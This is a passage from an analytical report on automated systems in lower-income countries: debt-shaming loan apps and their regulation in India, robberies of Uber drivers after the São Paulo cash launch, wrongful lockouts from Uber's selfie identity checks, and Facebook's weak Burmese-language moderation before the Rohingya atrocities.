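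Journalists and researchers have linked suicides in India, Pakistan and the Philippines to this kind of harassment. One borrower in the 2022 Indian study described attempting suicide after a lender contacted people they knew. In November 2026 a 31-year-old police constable in Hyderabad died by suicide. He had borrowed 40,000 rupees from a loan app about four months earlier, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Loan App Harassment Claims Constable's Life In Hyderabad* (2026). *Police constable dies by suicide* (Maloth, 2026) reports an allegation that the app's operators had threatened to send altered nude photographs of him and his wife to relatives and villagers.

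These accounts are strong evidence that collectors make such threats, but they cannot show how many deaths the threats have caused. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and people whom collectors threaten are often also in serious debt, which is a danger in itself. News reports written within days of a death also usually rest on what the police and the family believe.

### What the Reserve Bank's working group found

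The working group had four members from the central bank and two from outside, one of them a cybersecurity specialist. It took submissions from 36 parties, including app stores, police forces, lenders and consumer groups, and surveyed 76 banks and 75 licensed non-bank lenders. It also searched app stores for loan apps aimed at Indian Android users. Between 1 January and 28 February 2021, it found about 1,100 across some 81 stores and classed about 600 as illegal.

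That figure counts lenders operating outside the law, not lenders that mistreated their borrowers. The Reserve Bank's portal, Sachet, received about 2,562 complaints against loan apps from January 2020 to March 2021. Most concerned companies and individuals that the bank did not regulate, but a significant share concerned apps working with licensed lenders, especially small ones.

The monthly complaint figures mostly reflect publicity. Sachet received 133 complaints from September to November 2020 and then 919 in December, when the bank publicly warned about unauthorised apps and told people where to complain. Abuse is unlikely to have risen twentyfold in a month. The group noted a steady decline after January 2021 but cautioned that it was still early. The decline did not last. Inc42's *Digital Lending Apps* reports about 13,000 complaints in part of the financial year that began in April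 2022.

India already had rules against this behaviour. The Reserve Bank's codes barred licensed lenders and their agents from humiliating borrowers in public or intruding on the privacy of their relatives, referees and friends. In June 2020 the bank reminded lenders that the codes covered loans made through apps. According to the working group, supervisors still struggled because most of the apps had no link to any regulated lender, the licensed firms behind some of the others were small and lightly supervised, and the agencies involved had no established way to act together.

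Some firms also got round the licensing system by using another company's licence. An unlicensed platform found and assessed the borrowers, and a small licensed lender put the loans on its books. The platform promised to cover default losses up to an agreed share, so it carried most of a lender's risk without meeting a lender's obligations. Borrowers could find it hard to tell whom they owed or where to complain.

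The group reported that recovery agents used contacts and photographs to harass people, but it opposed a blanket ban on sensitive permissions because it thought a ban would hold back innovation. It wanted rules to focus on how lenders used data rather than on what they collected. But once an unlicensed lender has copied a contact list, a regulator has almost no way to control what happens to it. Akanji and colleagues also found several apps that provided their core lending service without any sensitive permissions, which suggests that a ban would have done little harm to honest lenders.

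### India's rules from 2022 to 2026

The Reserve Bank issued guidelines in September 2022. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Fraudulent Loan Apps* (2023), the guidelines required money to move directly between the borrower's bank account and the licensed lender's, and made the lender responsible for the conduct of its agents. A platform could no longer charge the borrower fees of its own.

In May 2025 the Reserve Bank of India (2025) consolidated its instructions into a single set of Digital Lending Directions. Apps run by licensed lenders or their agents must not access a phone's contact list, call logs or files. They may use the camera, microphone or location once, with consent, to sign up a customer and check their identity. The bank had therefore adopted the kind of ban its working group advised against. The Directions also require lenders to record a borrower's age, occupation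 and income before making a loan, and to give the borrower at least one day to withdraw without penalty.

The Directions bind only banks and other licensed financial institutions, so they don't cover illegal lenders. In July 2025 the central bank opened a public directory of licensed lenders' apps to help borrowers tell the difference, but the lenders supply the entries and the central bank does not check them. The working group had proposed that an independent agency verify each app before any store could distribute it. The government relies on other powers to deal with unlicensed apps. The IT ministry can order internet companies to block them, according to a government statement republished on the tax website TaxTMI.

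The Reserve Bank's newest rules, issued in August 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, cover loan recovery. According to Kumar's *RBI curbs coercive loan recovery practices* (2026), they forbid agents to threaten or publicly humiliate borrowers, relatives, friends or co-workers, and generally limit calls and visits to between 8 am and 7 pm. Much of this repeats the older codes in more detail. A newer rule lets lenders use software that disables a borrower's phone or laptop only if they financed the device. Business Today's *RBI tightens loan recovery rules, bars harassment and strengthens borrower protection* (2026) describes detailed guidelines for this technology. Locking a phone remotely needs no human collector, so automation has begun to reach debt collection, where people used to do the harm.

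### Google as gatekeeper

Google can act against unlicensed lenders that a central bank cannot reach, because most borrowers in India find loan apps in its Play Store. At first it acted largely on lists from the authorities. According to the working group, police in Hyderabad and Chennai, the Intelligence Bureau and the IT ministry had reported 390 apps to Google, though some may have been counted more than once. Google removed 205 for breaking its policies and another 32 because their developers had not supplied documents. It judged 88 compliant.

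Removals then increased sharply. The Ministry of Finance's *Illegal Loan Apps* (2024) says that Google reviewed between 3,500 and 4,000 loan apps from April 2021 to July 2022 and suspended or removed more than 2,500. Google removed over 2,200 more in the year from September 2022. The combined total is more than four times the 1,100 apps that the working group had counted across all stores. Google may have defined loan apps more broadly, but more likely new apps kept replacing the ones it removed.

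The government also sent Google a list of 442 apps used by licensed lenders, and Google changed its policy to allow only apps from licensed lenders or their partners. Checking an app against a list of approved ones is easier than searching for bad ones, because an operator can rename an app more easily than it can get a licence. But Google controls only one store, and lenders can also distribute apps through their own websites and social media. The complaints from Hyderabad in 2026 show that some operators still find borrowers.

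### Whether debt shaming is an AI failure

Automation contributed by making it cheap to lend small sums to millions of strangers and by letting lenders copy a borrower's entire address book in seconds. People wrote the threats and chose to send the messages.

Access to contacts matters far more to debt shaming than the scoring model does, and an app can read a contact list with a few lines of ordinary code. If experienced loan officers replaced the model but the apps still copied contacts, collectors could carry on as before. If the model stayed but the phone blocked access to contacts, collectors would have to pester the borrower alone or find friends and relatives by slower means.

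The contact-guessing software comes closer to an AI failure. When it mistook a distant acquaintance for a close friend, its mistake led collectors to harass that person. A more accurate program would have been little better, though, because it would have sent the collectors to the borrower's mother instead.

Shaming is also indirectly linked to credit scoring. Suppose a lender pays out 3,000 rupees and is owed 3,900 a week later. Ignoring other costs, it breaks even when about 23% of borrowers default. If a third would default when left alone, the lender can either choose borrowers more carefully or frighten more of them into paying. The working group reported that some lenders with no collectors in the field used phone data to force repayment. Frightening borrowers costs such a firm little. Shaming can therefore make up for a poor scoring model, but it also spoils the data for the next one,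 because loans repaid out of fear look like successes.

Debt shaming is therefore best understood as abuse by people using automated tools, with only a small part of the harm coming from model errors. That assessment could change if collectors use image generators to make altered photographs, because AI would then supply the threat as well as the means of delivering it. The Indian record has few lessons about accuracy for designers of credit models. It is much more useful to companies that make phones and run app stores, because it shows that collectors can use a permission granted for one purpose against a borrower who misses a payment.

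### Whether the warnings crossed borders

The same practice led to official action in several countries within about four years. The table lists some of the main steps and when the authorities took them, which may have been long after the abuse began.

| Date | Place | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2019 | Philippines | Securities regulator bars lenders from contacting people on a borrower's contact list, except guarantors |
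| December 2020 | India | Central bank warns the public about unauthorised loan apps |
| August 2021 | Nigeria | Information-technology agency fines an app-based lender 10 million naira for breaches of privacy |
| December 2021 | Kenya | Parliament gives the central bank power over digital lenders |
| March 2022 | Kenya | Licensing begins, under rules against using contacts to collect debts |
| August 2022 | Nigeria | Consumer-protection agency issues interim rules for digital lenders |
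| September 2022 | India | Central bank issues guidelines on digital lending |
| April 2023 | Google | Company tightens its policy on loan apps in India, Kenya and Nigeria |

Sixteen months before the Reserve Bank of India's public warning, the Philippine regulator had already written a specific rule against calling a borrower's contacts. Yet the working group's chapters on foreign practice do not discuss the Philippines, Kenya, Nigeria or Indonesia. On consumer protection, they cite payday-loan rules in Australia, Britain, Ireland and South Africa, such as price caps and risk warnings. Those rules address the cost of small loans. The closest comparisons for debt shaming would have been other countries where lenders worked through phones. The group's members may have known about the Philippine rule, but they recommended against banning sensitive app permissions.

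Google was better placed to spot the pattern, because it distributed loan apps in all these countries. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report from April 2023 on Google's policy change for India, Kenya and Nigeria. The fact that one update covered three countries suggests that Google had by then recognised a shared problem, more than three and a half years after the Philippine rule. Its policy now bars personal-loan apps from requesting eight permissions, including access to contacts, photographs and precise location. Lenders in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Thailand must also prove that they hold a licence.

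Akanji and colleagues tested how well these rules worked. They used language models, with expert checks, to translate each country's regulations into a list of forbidden Android permissions, then compared the lists with the permissions each app declared in its code. Of 342 apps that national regulators had approved, 141 requested a permission their country banned and 147 requested one Google banned. A regulator or a store could have found these breaches automatically before approving the apps, though declaring a permission does not prove that a lender misuses it.

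The team then ran 148 of the apps that seemed capable of sending out private data, including some that regulators had already struck off. Thirty-seven sent private data as soon as they had permission, before the user had registered. Most of these sent only the phone's location, but six sent contacts, text messages, details of images and a list of installed apps. Applying for loans would have required real identity documents, so the researchers stopped before that step and could not observe what other apps collected later. They reported their findings to Google and the national regulators, and Google removed 93 apps.

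Google's list also bans access to the contact list but not to the call log, so an app can instead read whom the borrower has phoned recently, which may be even more useful to a collector. Some governments, including Nigeria's, had already banned both, but 23 approved Nigerian apps requested the call log while requesting nothing on Google's list.

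## Uber's cash rides in São Paulo and face checks in India

Uber manages its drivers mainly through software, a practice researchers call algorithmic management. Its app offers them trips, sets the price, checks their identity and can suspend them, often without any manager speaking to them. Two changes to the app in lower-income countries led to serious complaints from drivers. Uber let passengers pay in cash, first in India and then in Brazil, and robberies involving its drivers in São Paulo rose steeply. It also began asking Indian drivers for selfies to prove who they were, and some later said the check had locked them out of work.

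### Passengers without a card to trace

Uber had traditionally charged each ride to a registered credit card, which also helped it identify passengers and find them after a crime. But only about 20% of payments in Brazil were digital, so a cards-only service excluded many customers. Uber first accepted cash in India in May 2015, considered it a success, and extended it across Asia and Latin America the next year, reaching São Paulo in July 2016. Drivers and police told Reuters that accepting cash let robbers open an account under a false name, order a ride and ambush the driver. Fortune published the Reuters investigation as *Uber Drivers Are Being Murdered and Robbed in Brazil* (Toh, 2017).

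In September 2016 a teenage couple with a false name on their account stabbed Osvaldo Luis Modolo Filho, a 52-year-old driver, and took his car. Uber called him its first driver to be murdered in Brazil. By the following February police had confirmed six more murders.

Reuters obtained São Paulo's crime records for 2016. Robberies involving Uber drivers averaged 13 a month from January to July and 141 a month from August to December. Robberies involving taxi drivers rose by a third over the same period, and robberies of all kinds in the city rose by about 6%. The Uber figures may include some attacks on passengers, and they probably miss many attacks on drivers because police did not always record the name of the app.

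Taxi drivers in São Paulo protected themselves by staying in safer neighbourhoods and turning down risky trips. Uber drivers could not easily do the same, because the app showed them the destination only after they had accepted a ride, and Uber could ban drivers who then refused to go. Modolo Filho's passengers wanted to cross Heliópolis, the most populous slum in Brazil.

Accepting cash was a business decision, and registering passengers without a card required no AI. Software contributed through the rules for assigning trips. Drivers couldn't see the destination and refuse the trip without penalty, so they lost some of the protection a taxi driver has. Uber used the same rules worldwide, but they became much more dangerous when it combined them with anonymous passengers in a city with a lot of violent crime.

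### Whether each trip became more dangerous

Attacks rose about 10.8-fold (141 ÷ 13). Uber told Reuters that its São Paulo operations had grown 15-fold over the course of 2016, and that it was unclear whether cash or the growth in business explained the rise in crime. Dividing 10.8 by 15 suggests that the risk per trip fell by more than a quarter. But the two figures measure different things. The first compares an average month after July with an average month before August, while the second appears to compare the end of the year with the beginning. The correct calculation is:

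change in attacks per trip = (141 ÷ 13) ÷ g ≈ 10.8 ÷ g

Here g is the average number of trips a month from August to December, divided by the average from January to July. Uber declined to give monthly ride figures, so nobody outside the company can calculate g. The table shows three ways trips could have grown 15-fold between January and December.

| Pattern of growth in trips | g | Attacks per trip after July, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
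| --- | --- | --- |
| None until July, then a jump to 15 times the old level in August | 15 | 0.7 |
| None until July, then the same percentage every month | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| The same percentage every month from January | 4.1 | 2.6 |

The rate would have fallen only if trips after July averaged more than 10.8 times their earlier level. That would have required most of the year's growth to come in August and September. A rise in the rate therefore seems more likely than a fall, but the records are not enough to confirm it. "Operations" might refer to drivers or revenue instead of trips. Police may also have become more likely to write "Uber" in their reports as the service grew familiar, especially after a widely publicised murder. That would have raised the count without any extra attacks.

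The taxi figures help only a little. If the danger to all drivers rose by a third, 13 attacks a month would have become about 17, and trips would have had to grow about 8-fold to account for the rest of the increase. But the taxi figure is also a count, not a rate per trip. Taxis may have lost passengers to Uber that year, and if so, the risk per taxi trip rose by more than a third.

Even a reliable overall rate would not isolate the effect of cash. Riders paid cash for most Uber trips in São Paulo's outer boroughs, where the company also found many of its new customers, so the average trip may have become riskier because more trips went to dangerous places. To separate the effect of cash from that of location, an analyst would need Uber's monthly trips by district, hour and payment method, and police reports matched to individual trips. The analyst could then compare cash and card rides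 in the same district at the same hour, and new accounts with old ones. Uber had the trip records and the police had the crime reports, but neither published a combined analysis.

Uncertainty about the attack rate did not justify delay, because the averages imply about 700 attacks in the last five months of 2016 and drivers had already proposed a cheap precaution.

### Why India's experience misled Uber

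Andrew Macdonald, Uber's general manager for the region, said that before accepting cash in Brazil the company had tested it in nearly 100 cities without seeing a spike in crime. Early deployment in India and elsewhere had falsely reassured Uber. Macdonald later called Brazil "somewhat of a unique challenge", and Toh notes that its murder rate was nearly ten times India's. Cash removed a safeguard against violent passengers, and tests in places with fewer violent passengers could not show how much that safeguard mattered. The tests may also have missed some harm, since the only account of them comes from Uber.

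Uber had a second chance to notice the problem when it studied whether cash endangered drivers in São Paulo, but it concluded that cash did not. Someone involved in introducing cash told Reuters that the company had done the study too soon after the launch, and that nobody wanted to find a problem when cash was bringing in so much business. In October 2016 Macdonald described worried drivers as "a bit emotional", a remark he admitted in February 2017 had been a mistake.

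The day after Modolo Filho's death, drivers protested and asked Uber to check passengers' CPF, a tax number that Brazilian shops and restaurants routinely request. Uber began requiring the number from new cash users across Brazil five months later, six days after Reuters sent the company detailed questions. It was also testing an option for drivers to refuse cash and an algorithm to block new cash users who behaved oddly, such as by cancelling several rides.

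By 2018 Uber was using machine learning to block trips it considered risky, Gadgets 360 (2018) reported when the company announced a 250 million reais ($64 million) safety technology centre in São Paulo. Sachin Kansal, who ran safety products, argued that cash served people who had no credit card and probably most needed reliable transport. That is a serious argument for keeping cash, but it also means a mistaken block leaves the same people without a ride. Kansal declined to say how many trips the system had flagged, so outsiders could not judge how many attacks it prevented or how many honest passengers it turned away.

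### How a selfie check rejects the right driver

Uber's face check, called Real-Time ID Check, was meant to stop a different kind of impostor, someone driving on another person's account. Three of its developers explained the design in *Engineering Safety with Uber's Real-Time ID Check* (Sachdeva, Kovalev and Bajaj, 2017). The app asks a driver for a selfie and sends it to Microsoft's Face API, an online face-analysis service. The service first looks for a face in the picture. If it finds one, it measures features such as the position of the eyes and the shape of the face, compares them with those in the photograph on the driver's account, and returns a confidence score. Uber then applies a threshold:

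accept the selfie if score ≥ threshold

The system can accept an impostor who scores above the threshold (a false match) or reject the real driver for scoring below it (a false non-match). Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and a driver scores 0.9 in daylight but 0.6 at dusk, so the dusk selfie fails. If Uber lowered the threshold to 0.55, the driver would pass, but so might a cousin who scores 0.58. A threshold can prevent both errors only if every genuine selfie scores higher than every impostor's.

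Anything that makes the selfie differ from the stored profile photo lowers the score. Jernej Kavka, a technology consultant with access to Microsoft's software, explained some causes in MIT Technology Review's *Uber's Facial Recognition Is Locking Indian Drivers Out of Their Accounts* (2022). A beard can hide the chin, while dim light or a poor camera blurs the edges that the software relies on. Uber reported that unclear profile photos had caused most mismatches, and a driver with a bad one may fail repeatedly however good the selfie is.

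Independent tests found the same weaknesses in face detection, the first step of a face check. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested commercial services on deliberately degraded photographs. Error rates were far below 1% on clean images and at least 7% on degraded ones, and the services did worse on faces that were dimly lit, darker-skinned or older. MIT Technology Review describes an audit in which Smriti Parsheera and Gaurav Jain gave four commercial tools pictures of 32,184 Indian election candidates. Microsoft's tool did worst, failing to find a face in more than 1,000 pictures, or over 3%. Neither test used Uber drivers' selfies, so these percentages are not estimates of how often drivers fail Uber's checks.

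Uber had a much more favourable figure. Sullivan (2016), in *Selfies and Security*, announced that the company had "ultimately verified" more than 99% of drivers in its pilot. That figure counts drivers who passed in the end, including any who needed several attempts or a human's help, and covers only a few months. Rare errors add up when the checks never stop. If each check has a probability p of wrongly locking out a driver, and errors are independent, then:

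probability of at least one wrongful lockout in n checks = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the check makes an error one time in 200, a driver who takes 150 checks has a 53% chance of at least one wrongful lockout. In practice, a driver with a scratched camera or a poor profile photo keeps failing, so fewer drivers would be locked out, but each more often. Even so, a check that succeeds more than 99% of the time can lock out a large share of the workforce within a few years.

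### What 150 Indian drivers reported

Almost half of the 150 Uber drivers in MIT Technology Review's survey said that selfie problems had locked them out of their accounts, temporarily or permanently. Many blamed a haircut, a shaved head or facial hair, and others poor light. Adnan Taqi, a Mumbai driver who works 18 hours at a stretch, lost access for 48 hours after taking a selfie around dusk, and for a week after taking one with a few days' stubble. Santosh Kumar, in Hyderabad, said he pulled over under a streetlight whenever the app asked for a picture at night.

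The survey cannot show what share of India's roughly 600,000 Uber drivers had this experience. *How I Investigated the Impact of Facial Recognition on Uber Drivers* (Pulitzer Center, 2023) describes how the reporter, Varsha Bansal, planned a random sample but struggled to get any answers. Uber representatives stopped her from interviewing drivers at Bangalore airport. She collected about 250 responses through union leaders, journalism students and phone calls, and kept 150 after removing duplicates, irrelevant answers and responses from 85 drivers who worked for Ola, an Indian rival.

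The survey's main weakness is its recruitment rather than its size, because a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. If a lockout made a driver four times as likely to answer, a survey result of 50% would correspond to a true figure of only 20%, though that would still be a great many drivers. Drivers were also guessing at the causes, because Uber did not tell them why a selfie had failed.

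Uber replied after publication that it never deactivates an account on facial recognition alone. It said that at least two people examine each mismatch, in less than 25 seconds, and that the software can handle changes of hair. In response, the magazine removed its opening anecdote about one driver. Uber had also disputed one of the first Indian complaints, from a driver who blamed his shaved head for getting blocked. It told IBTimes India that he had repeatedly broken its community guidelines (*Uber driver alleges getting blocked after shaving head*).

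Those corrections are a good reason to doubt any single driver's explanation. But Uber's reply is hard to reconcile with a lockout like Taqi's. If two reviewers had looked at his selfie within 25 seconds and recognised him, he would not have lost two days' work. Only Uber's records could show whether the reviewers also got it wrong, the review did not happen as described, or Uber blocked him for some other reason.

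### Which country came first

Before bringing the checks to India, Uber announced them for China in April 2016, with software from the Chinese firm Face++, according to The Paypers' *Uber to use facial recognition in China for ID verification* (2016). *Uber introduces face recognition technology in China operations* (He) adds that the announcement came weeks after officials in Shenzhen found thousands of ride-hailing drivers with criminal records. The Microsoft version then started in the United States, and Uber's *Selfie powered Real-Time ID Check comes to India* (2017) cited the American results as proof that it worked.

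| Country | Launch of the Microsoft-based check | Early published evidence of trouble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | September 2016 | October 2020: research paper on drivers' experience |
| India | March 2017, in five cities | Early 2021: individual complaints; December 2022: survey |
| Britain | April 2020 | March 2021: union reports seven cases; October 2021: discrimination claims |

The American paper, *Took a Pic and Got Declined, Vexed and Perplexed* (Watkins, 2020), described a system that malfunctioned in variable conditions and left workers to bear the consequences. Indian drivers may well have lost access from 2017 onwards without anyone recording it.

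Uber's engineers understood the causes before the Indian launch. In an article published on 12 March 2017, the day before that launch, Sachdeva and colleagues described trouble with low light and cheap Android phones. They had made the screen white and bright to light the driver's face, and had moved face detection from the phone to Microsoft's servers. Neither change could fix a scratched lens. The complaints from India five years later are therefore evidence that these fixes did not fully solve a known problem.

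### The British cases

Uber adopted the checks in Britain under pressure from a regulator. Transport for London's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) explained why the agency, which licenses the city's minicabs, had refused Uber a new licence. Unauthorised drivers had put their own photographs on other people's accounts and made at least 14,000 trips, all of them uninsured. This endangered passengers, and a face check is a reasonable response.

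The regulator also made mistaken rejections more harmful to drivers. Uber had to report drivers it dismissed, and Transport for London (TfL) could then revoke their licences, which stopped them driving for Uber's competitors too. In July 2021 a magistrates' court ordered TfL to restore one driver's licence after finding that TfL had relied entirely on Uber's software. Computer Weekly's *TfL under fire for relying on Uber facial-verification data in licensing decisions* (2021) quotes the driver's solicitor, whose notes record that the court called the decision "perverse and unreasonable".

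Unions argued that the software was racially biased. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain alleged that it was five times more likely to cause darker-skinned workers to lose their jobs, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Union battles Uber over face-technology system* (2021). It is less clear that the software was at fault in the individual cases. In March 2021 the App Drivers & Couriers Union identified seven drivers whom Uber had dismissed after failed face or other identity checks. Uber commented on two of them in an article that the union republished as *Uber under pressure over facial recognition checks for drivers*. It said one driver had held up a photograph instead of taking a selfie, and that its reviewers had twice failed to recognise the other because he had grown a beard.

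The best-documented case is that of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who delivered for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire. On 30 April 2021 Uber told him it was closing his account because he had shared it with other people, and the next day it gave "continued mismatches" in his selfies as the reason. He complained that the algorithm was racist and asked for a human to look at the pictures. Uber later gave a fuller explanation, set out in the Employment Tribunals' judgment in *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022). Uber said he had taken 43 checks in under eight months. Software handled 36 and passed him every time. He chose human review for the other seven, and in December 2020 the reviewers rejected one dark photograph, which Uber later accepted was probably him. According to Uber, another automated system flagged log-in attempts the following April because their times and locations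 suggested that two people were sharing the account, which triggered the deactivation. Uber restored his access in September 2021 but did not tell him.

If that account is right, the most prominent case against Uber's face-matching software involved no error by the software. But no court tested the account. Manjang's lawyers said the records left out failed attempts that the app had asked him to repeat. The judge saw no documents supporting the log-in account and refused to dismiss the claim. The parties settled in March 2024, before the full hearing. The Equality and Human Rights Commission helped to fund the case, and its article *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* still attributed his removal to a failed recognition check and a subsequent automated process. In *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks*, The Independent reported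 Uber's denial that automated face verification was the reason.

Human review is also a weaker safeguard than Uber's statements imply. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) found that when people and software both did worse on one gender or skin type, the gaps were similar. James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps drivers obtain their data, argued that reviewers are reluctant to overrule a computer. Such reluctance could explain some of the other cases, but not Manjang's failed photograph, which Uber says went straight to human reviewers.

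The harm came from the whole process of checking and suspending workers, of which the matching software was one part. How much the software contributed is still uncertain, even in the best-documented cases. The same is true in India, where the records are much poorer. A platform's response to a mismatch matters as much as how often mismatches occur, because an error that delays a driver by a few minutes when corrected quickly can cost a month's income when it takes weeks of helpline calls to fix.

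### Whether India's lockouts warned anyone

By the time London's drivers had to use the check, Indian drivers had been taking selfies for three years. Uber could have measured how often those selfies failed and why, and Transport for London could have asked for the results. Yet in September 2020 Transport for London's director of licensing told a court that the system was at "a very early stage" and that she could not meaningfully comment on its effectiveness. This was true in London, but Uber had years of unpublished records from elsewhere.

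Information travelled from Britain to India instead. Bansal began her investigation partly because British drivers had already accused the software of failing people of colour. Those drivers had unions with lawyers, tribunals that could demand an explanation from Uber, and an equality regulator willing to pay for a case. Indian drivers had fewer legal protections, and a journalist had to gather their complaints with a questionnaire.

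Her survey led the Telangana Gig and Platform Workers Union to start collecting its own figures on lockouts so that it could petition Uber, with help from a co-founder of the New York Taxi Workers Alliance. The AI Incident Database also added an entry. There is no sign that Uber changed the check in response. The fault can occur in rich countries too. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that migrant delivery workers in the United States lost their accounts when a face check failed to recognise them after a change in appearance. Dim light and beards can cause the failure anywhere, but scratched cameras on cheap phones are a bigger problem where drivers earn less.

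### Algorithmic management in lower-income countries

Face checks are a small part of how platforms control work. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 Indian gig workers and 21 other people with a stake in the industry, including people who knew how the platforms recruit and manage workers. One of the two authors used to work for an Indian platform. The sample is too small to measure how common any practice is, but the interviews help explain how the systems affect people.

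The platforms have a good case that they create opportunities. A new worker can register cheaply on a phone and start earning within hours, a process that once took days. Kumar and Narayanan cite an earlier survey of food-delivery workers in which about 32% had been unemployed before joining, for an average of 5.4 months. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* adds that apps let some Indians get around the caste networks and personal connections that used to control entry to certain jobs. Selfie checks and location tracking also protect workers from account hijackers and passengers from unvetted drivers.

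The same workers often could not tell how the app divided up orders or calculated their pay. They described penalties for delays caused by traffic, and stakeholders described fines of a week's income or more and deactivations without due process. Warehouse targets stayed the same during floods and extreme heat. Workers used chat support more than any other feature, but it handled these disputes badly.

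Many of the workers had never heard the term "AI" and thought people at the company were making decisions that software made. If Uber's account is correct, Manjang made the opposite mistake and blamed software for a decision that people made. Workers who cannot see how a decision was made will misreport its cause in both directions, so the number of complaints about "the algorithm" is a poor measure of how often algorithms fail.

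*The State of AI Ethics Report* also describes India's informal sector as a place where platforms fine-tune their algorithms because there is little regulation. Uber's history only partly supports this. Uber tried cash payments in India first, but it introduced its face check in China and the United States before India.

Rajasthan passed India's first state law for gig workers in 2023, and Karnataka, Bihar, Jharkhand and Telangana have followed with acts or drafts. These measures broadly cover social security, complaints, termination and platforms' algorithms. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted Convention 193, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) describes as the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work, including on algorithmic management. The treaty could matter to many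 people, since the World Bank estimated that there were between 154 million and 435 million platform workers in 2023, according to *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* (Dragstra, 2026).

Each country must still ratify the treaty and write it into national law, as Garcia (2026) explains in *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*. In *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026), Privacy International welcomes the treaty's provisions on automated systems but finds some of the language vague. National laws will have to be more precise. Kumar and Narayanan recommend a legal right to an explanation and to human review of important automated decisions. Manjang's case suggests the explanation is the more valuable of the two. By Uber's account, human reviewers had already judged his photograph and got it wrong, and he could not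 challenge their decision because nobody had told him which picture had failed.

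## Facebook's content moderation in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar by mid-2018 but no staff or office there, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) it commissioned from BSR, a non-profit consultancy. Soldiers, officials and Buddhist nationalists had used Facebook for years to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, before Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against them in August 2017. After war broke out in Ethiopia in November 2020, critics accused the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, of much the same failures there.

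Myanmar had many laws about online speech, but they mostly put users at risk of prosecution. BSR described provisions vague enough for the authorities to use against critics, and few that protected people from abuse. The state could therefore punish people harshly for their posts while leaving Facebook itself lightly regulated.

### How Facebook promotes and removes posts

One automated system, ranking, decides the order in which posts appear in a user's feed. It predicts how likely the user is to react to each post and puts the highest scores at the top. A simplified version is:

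score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share)

Each P is a predicted probability, and the company chooses the weights, w. Suppose a like counts for 1, a comment for 10 and a share for 5. A festival photograph with a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share scores 0.45. A rumour about a rape with chances of 5%, 8% and 6% scores 1.15, so it ranks higher even though users are less likely to like it. A comment that calls the rumour a lie raises the rumour's score as much as a comment that agrees with it.

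Another system, the moderation classifier, estimates the probability that a post breaks Facebook's rules. Facebook can then delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Reviewers matter because most posts are harmless, so even a good classifier can flag more harmless posts than hateful ones. Suppose one post in 1,000 is hateful, and the classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 posts, it will flag 80 hateful ones and 999 harmless ones, and a reviewer who reads the language has to sort through all 1,079.

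### Why moderation was weakest in Burmese

A classifier learns from posts that people have already labelled, so a company needs reviewers in a language before it can automate much of their work. In mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin, according to Amnesty International (2022). Amnesty also cites a book by the journalists Cecilia Kang and Sheera Frenkel, who put the number at five in April 2018. In June 2018 Facebook told American legislators it had added dozens over two years, which is hard to reconcile with a total of five. It has never published a figure for 2017.

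Facebook hired quickly once the American press and Congress took an interest. Warofka (2018), writing for the company in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, announced that 99 reviewers had started work. If the earlier figure of five reviewers is right, Facebook went within seven months from one reviewer per 3.6 million users to one per roughly 200,000.

Burmese text was also hard for software to process. Most people in Myanmar used Zawgyi, an encoding in which many numeric codes represent different characters than they do in Unicode, the international standard. A classifier could therefore receive the same word as two unrelated strings. Warofka acknowledged that this made automatic detection harder. Lists of banned words also worked badly. The slur *kalar*, common in posts attacking Muslims, is also part of the ordinary Burmese words for "chair"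 and "split pea", so a search for it also returns harmless posts containing those words.

Facebook reported that its software was improving fast. In the last quarter of 2017 the software had found 13% of the hate speech that the company removed in Myanmar before any user reported it. By the third quarter of 2018 the share was 63%, out of about 64,000 items. But the calculation leaves out everything that Facebook missed:

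proactive rate = items found by software before a user report ÷ all items acted on

An internal Facebook document from July 2019, quoted by Amnesty, estimated that the company acted on about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. At that rate, if users posted 100,000 hateful items, Facebook would remove 2,000. If its software had found 1,260 of those, the proactive rate would be 63%, even with 98,000 hateful items still online. The 2% estimate was not specific to Myanmar, where the true share could have been higher or lower.

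### The warnings before 2017

BSR found that civil society groups had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012. That year the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, noticed inflammatory posts during deadly violence in Rakhine but reasonably thought that too few people were online for the posts to be decisive.

In July 2014, a false story spread online that two Muslim tea-shop owners in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee. The nationalist monk Wirathu shared it on his Facebook page with a call for Burmans to be ready. Four days of violence killed two people and injured at least 14. The authorities blocked Facebook in the city, reportedly after failing to reach the company. That same year, Matt Schissler, an academic working in Myanmar, warned that the growth of social media could strengthen people's justifications for mass violence.

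Before the 2017 atrocities, activists made several trips to Facebook's headquarters in California and, according to Amnesty, explicitly warned the company that it risked contributing to a genocide. In June 2017, two months before the army's campaign began, Facebook staff visiting Myanmar assured Victoire Rio, who worked for a technology centre in Yangon, that the company reviewed reported posts within six hours on average. She and her colleagues tested the claim and found that Facebook took more than 48 hours to review most reports, if it reviewed them at all.

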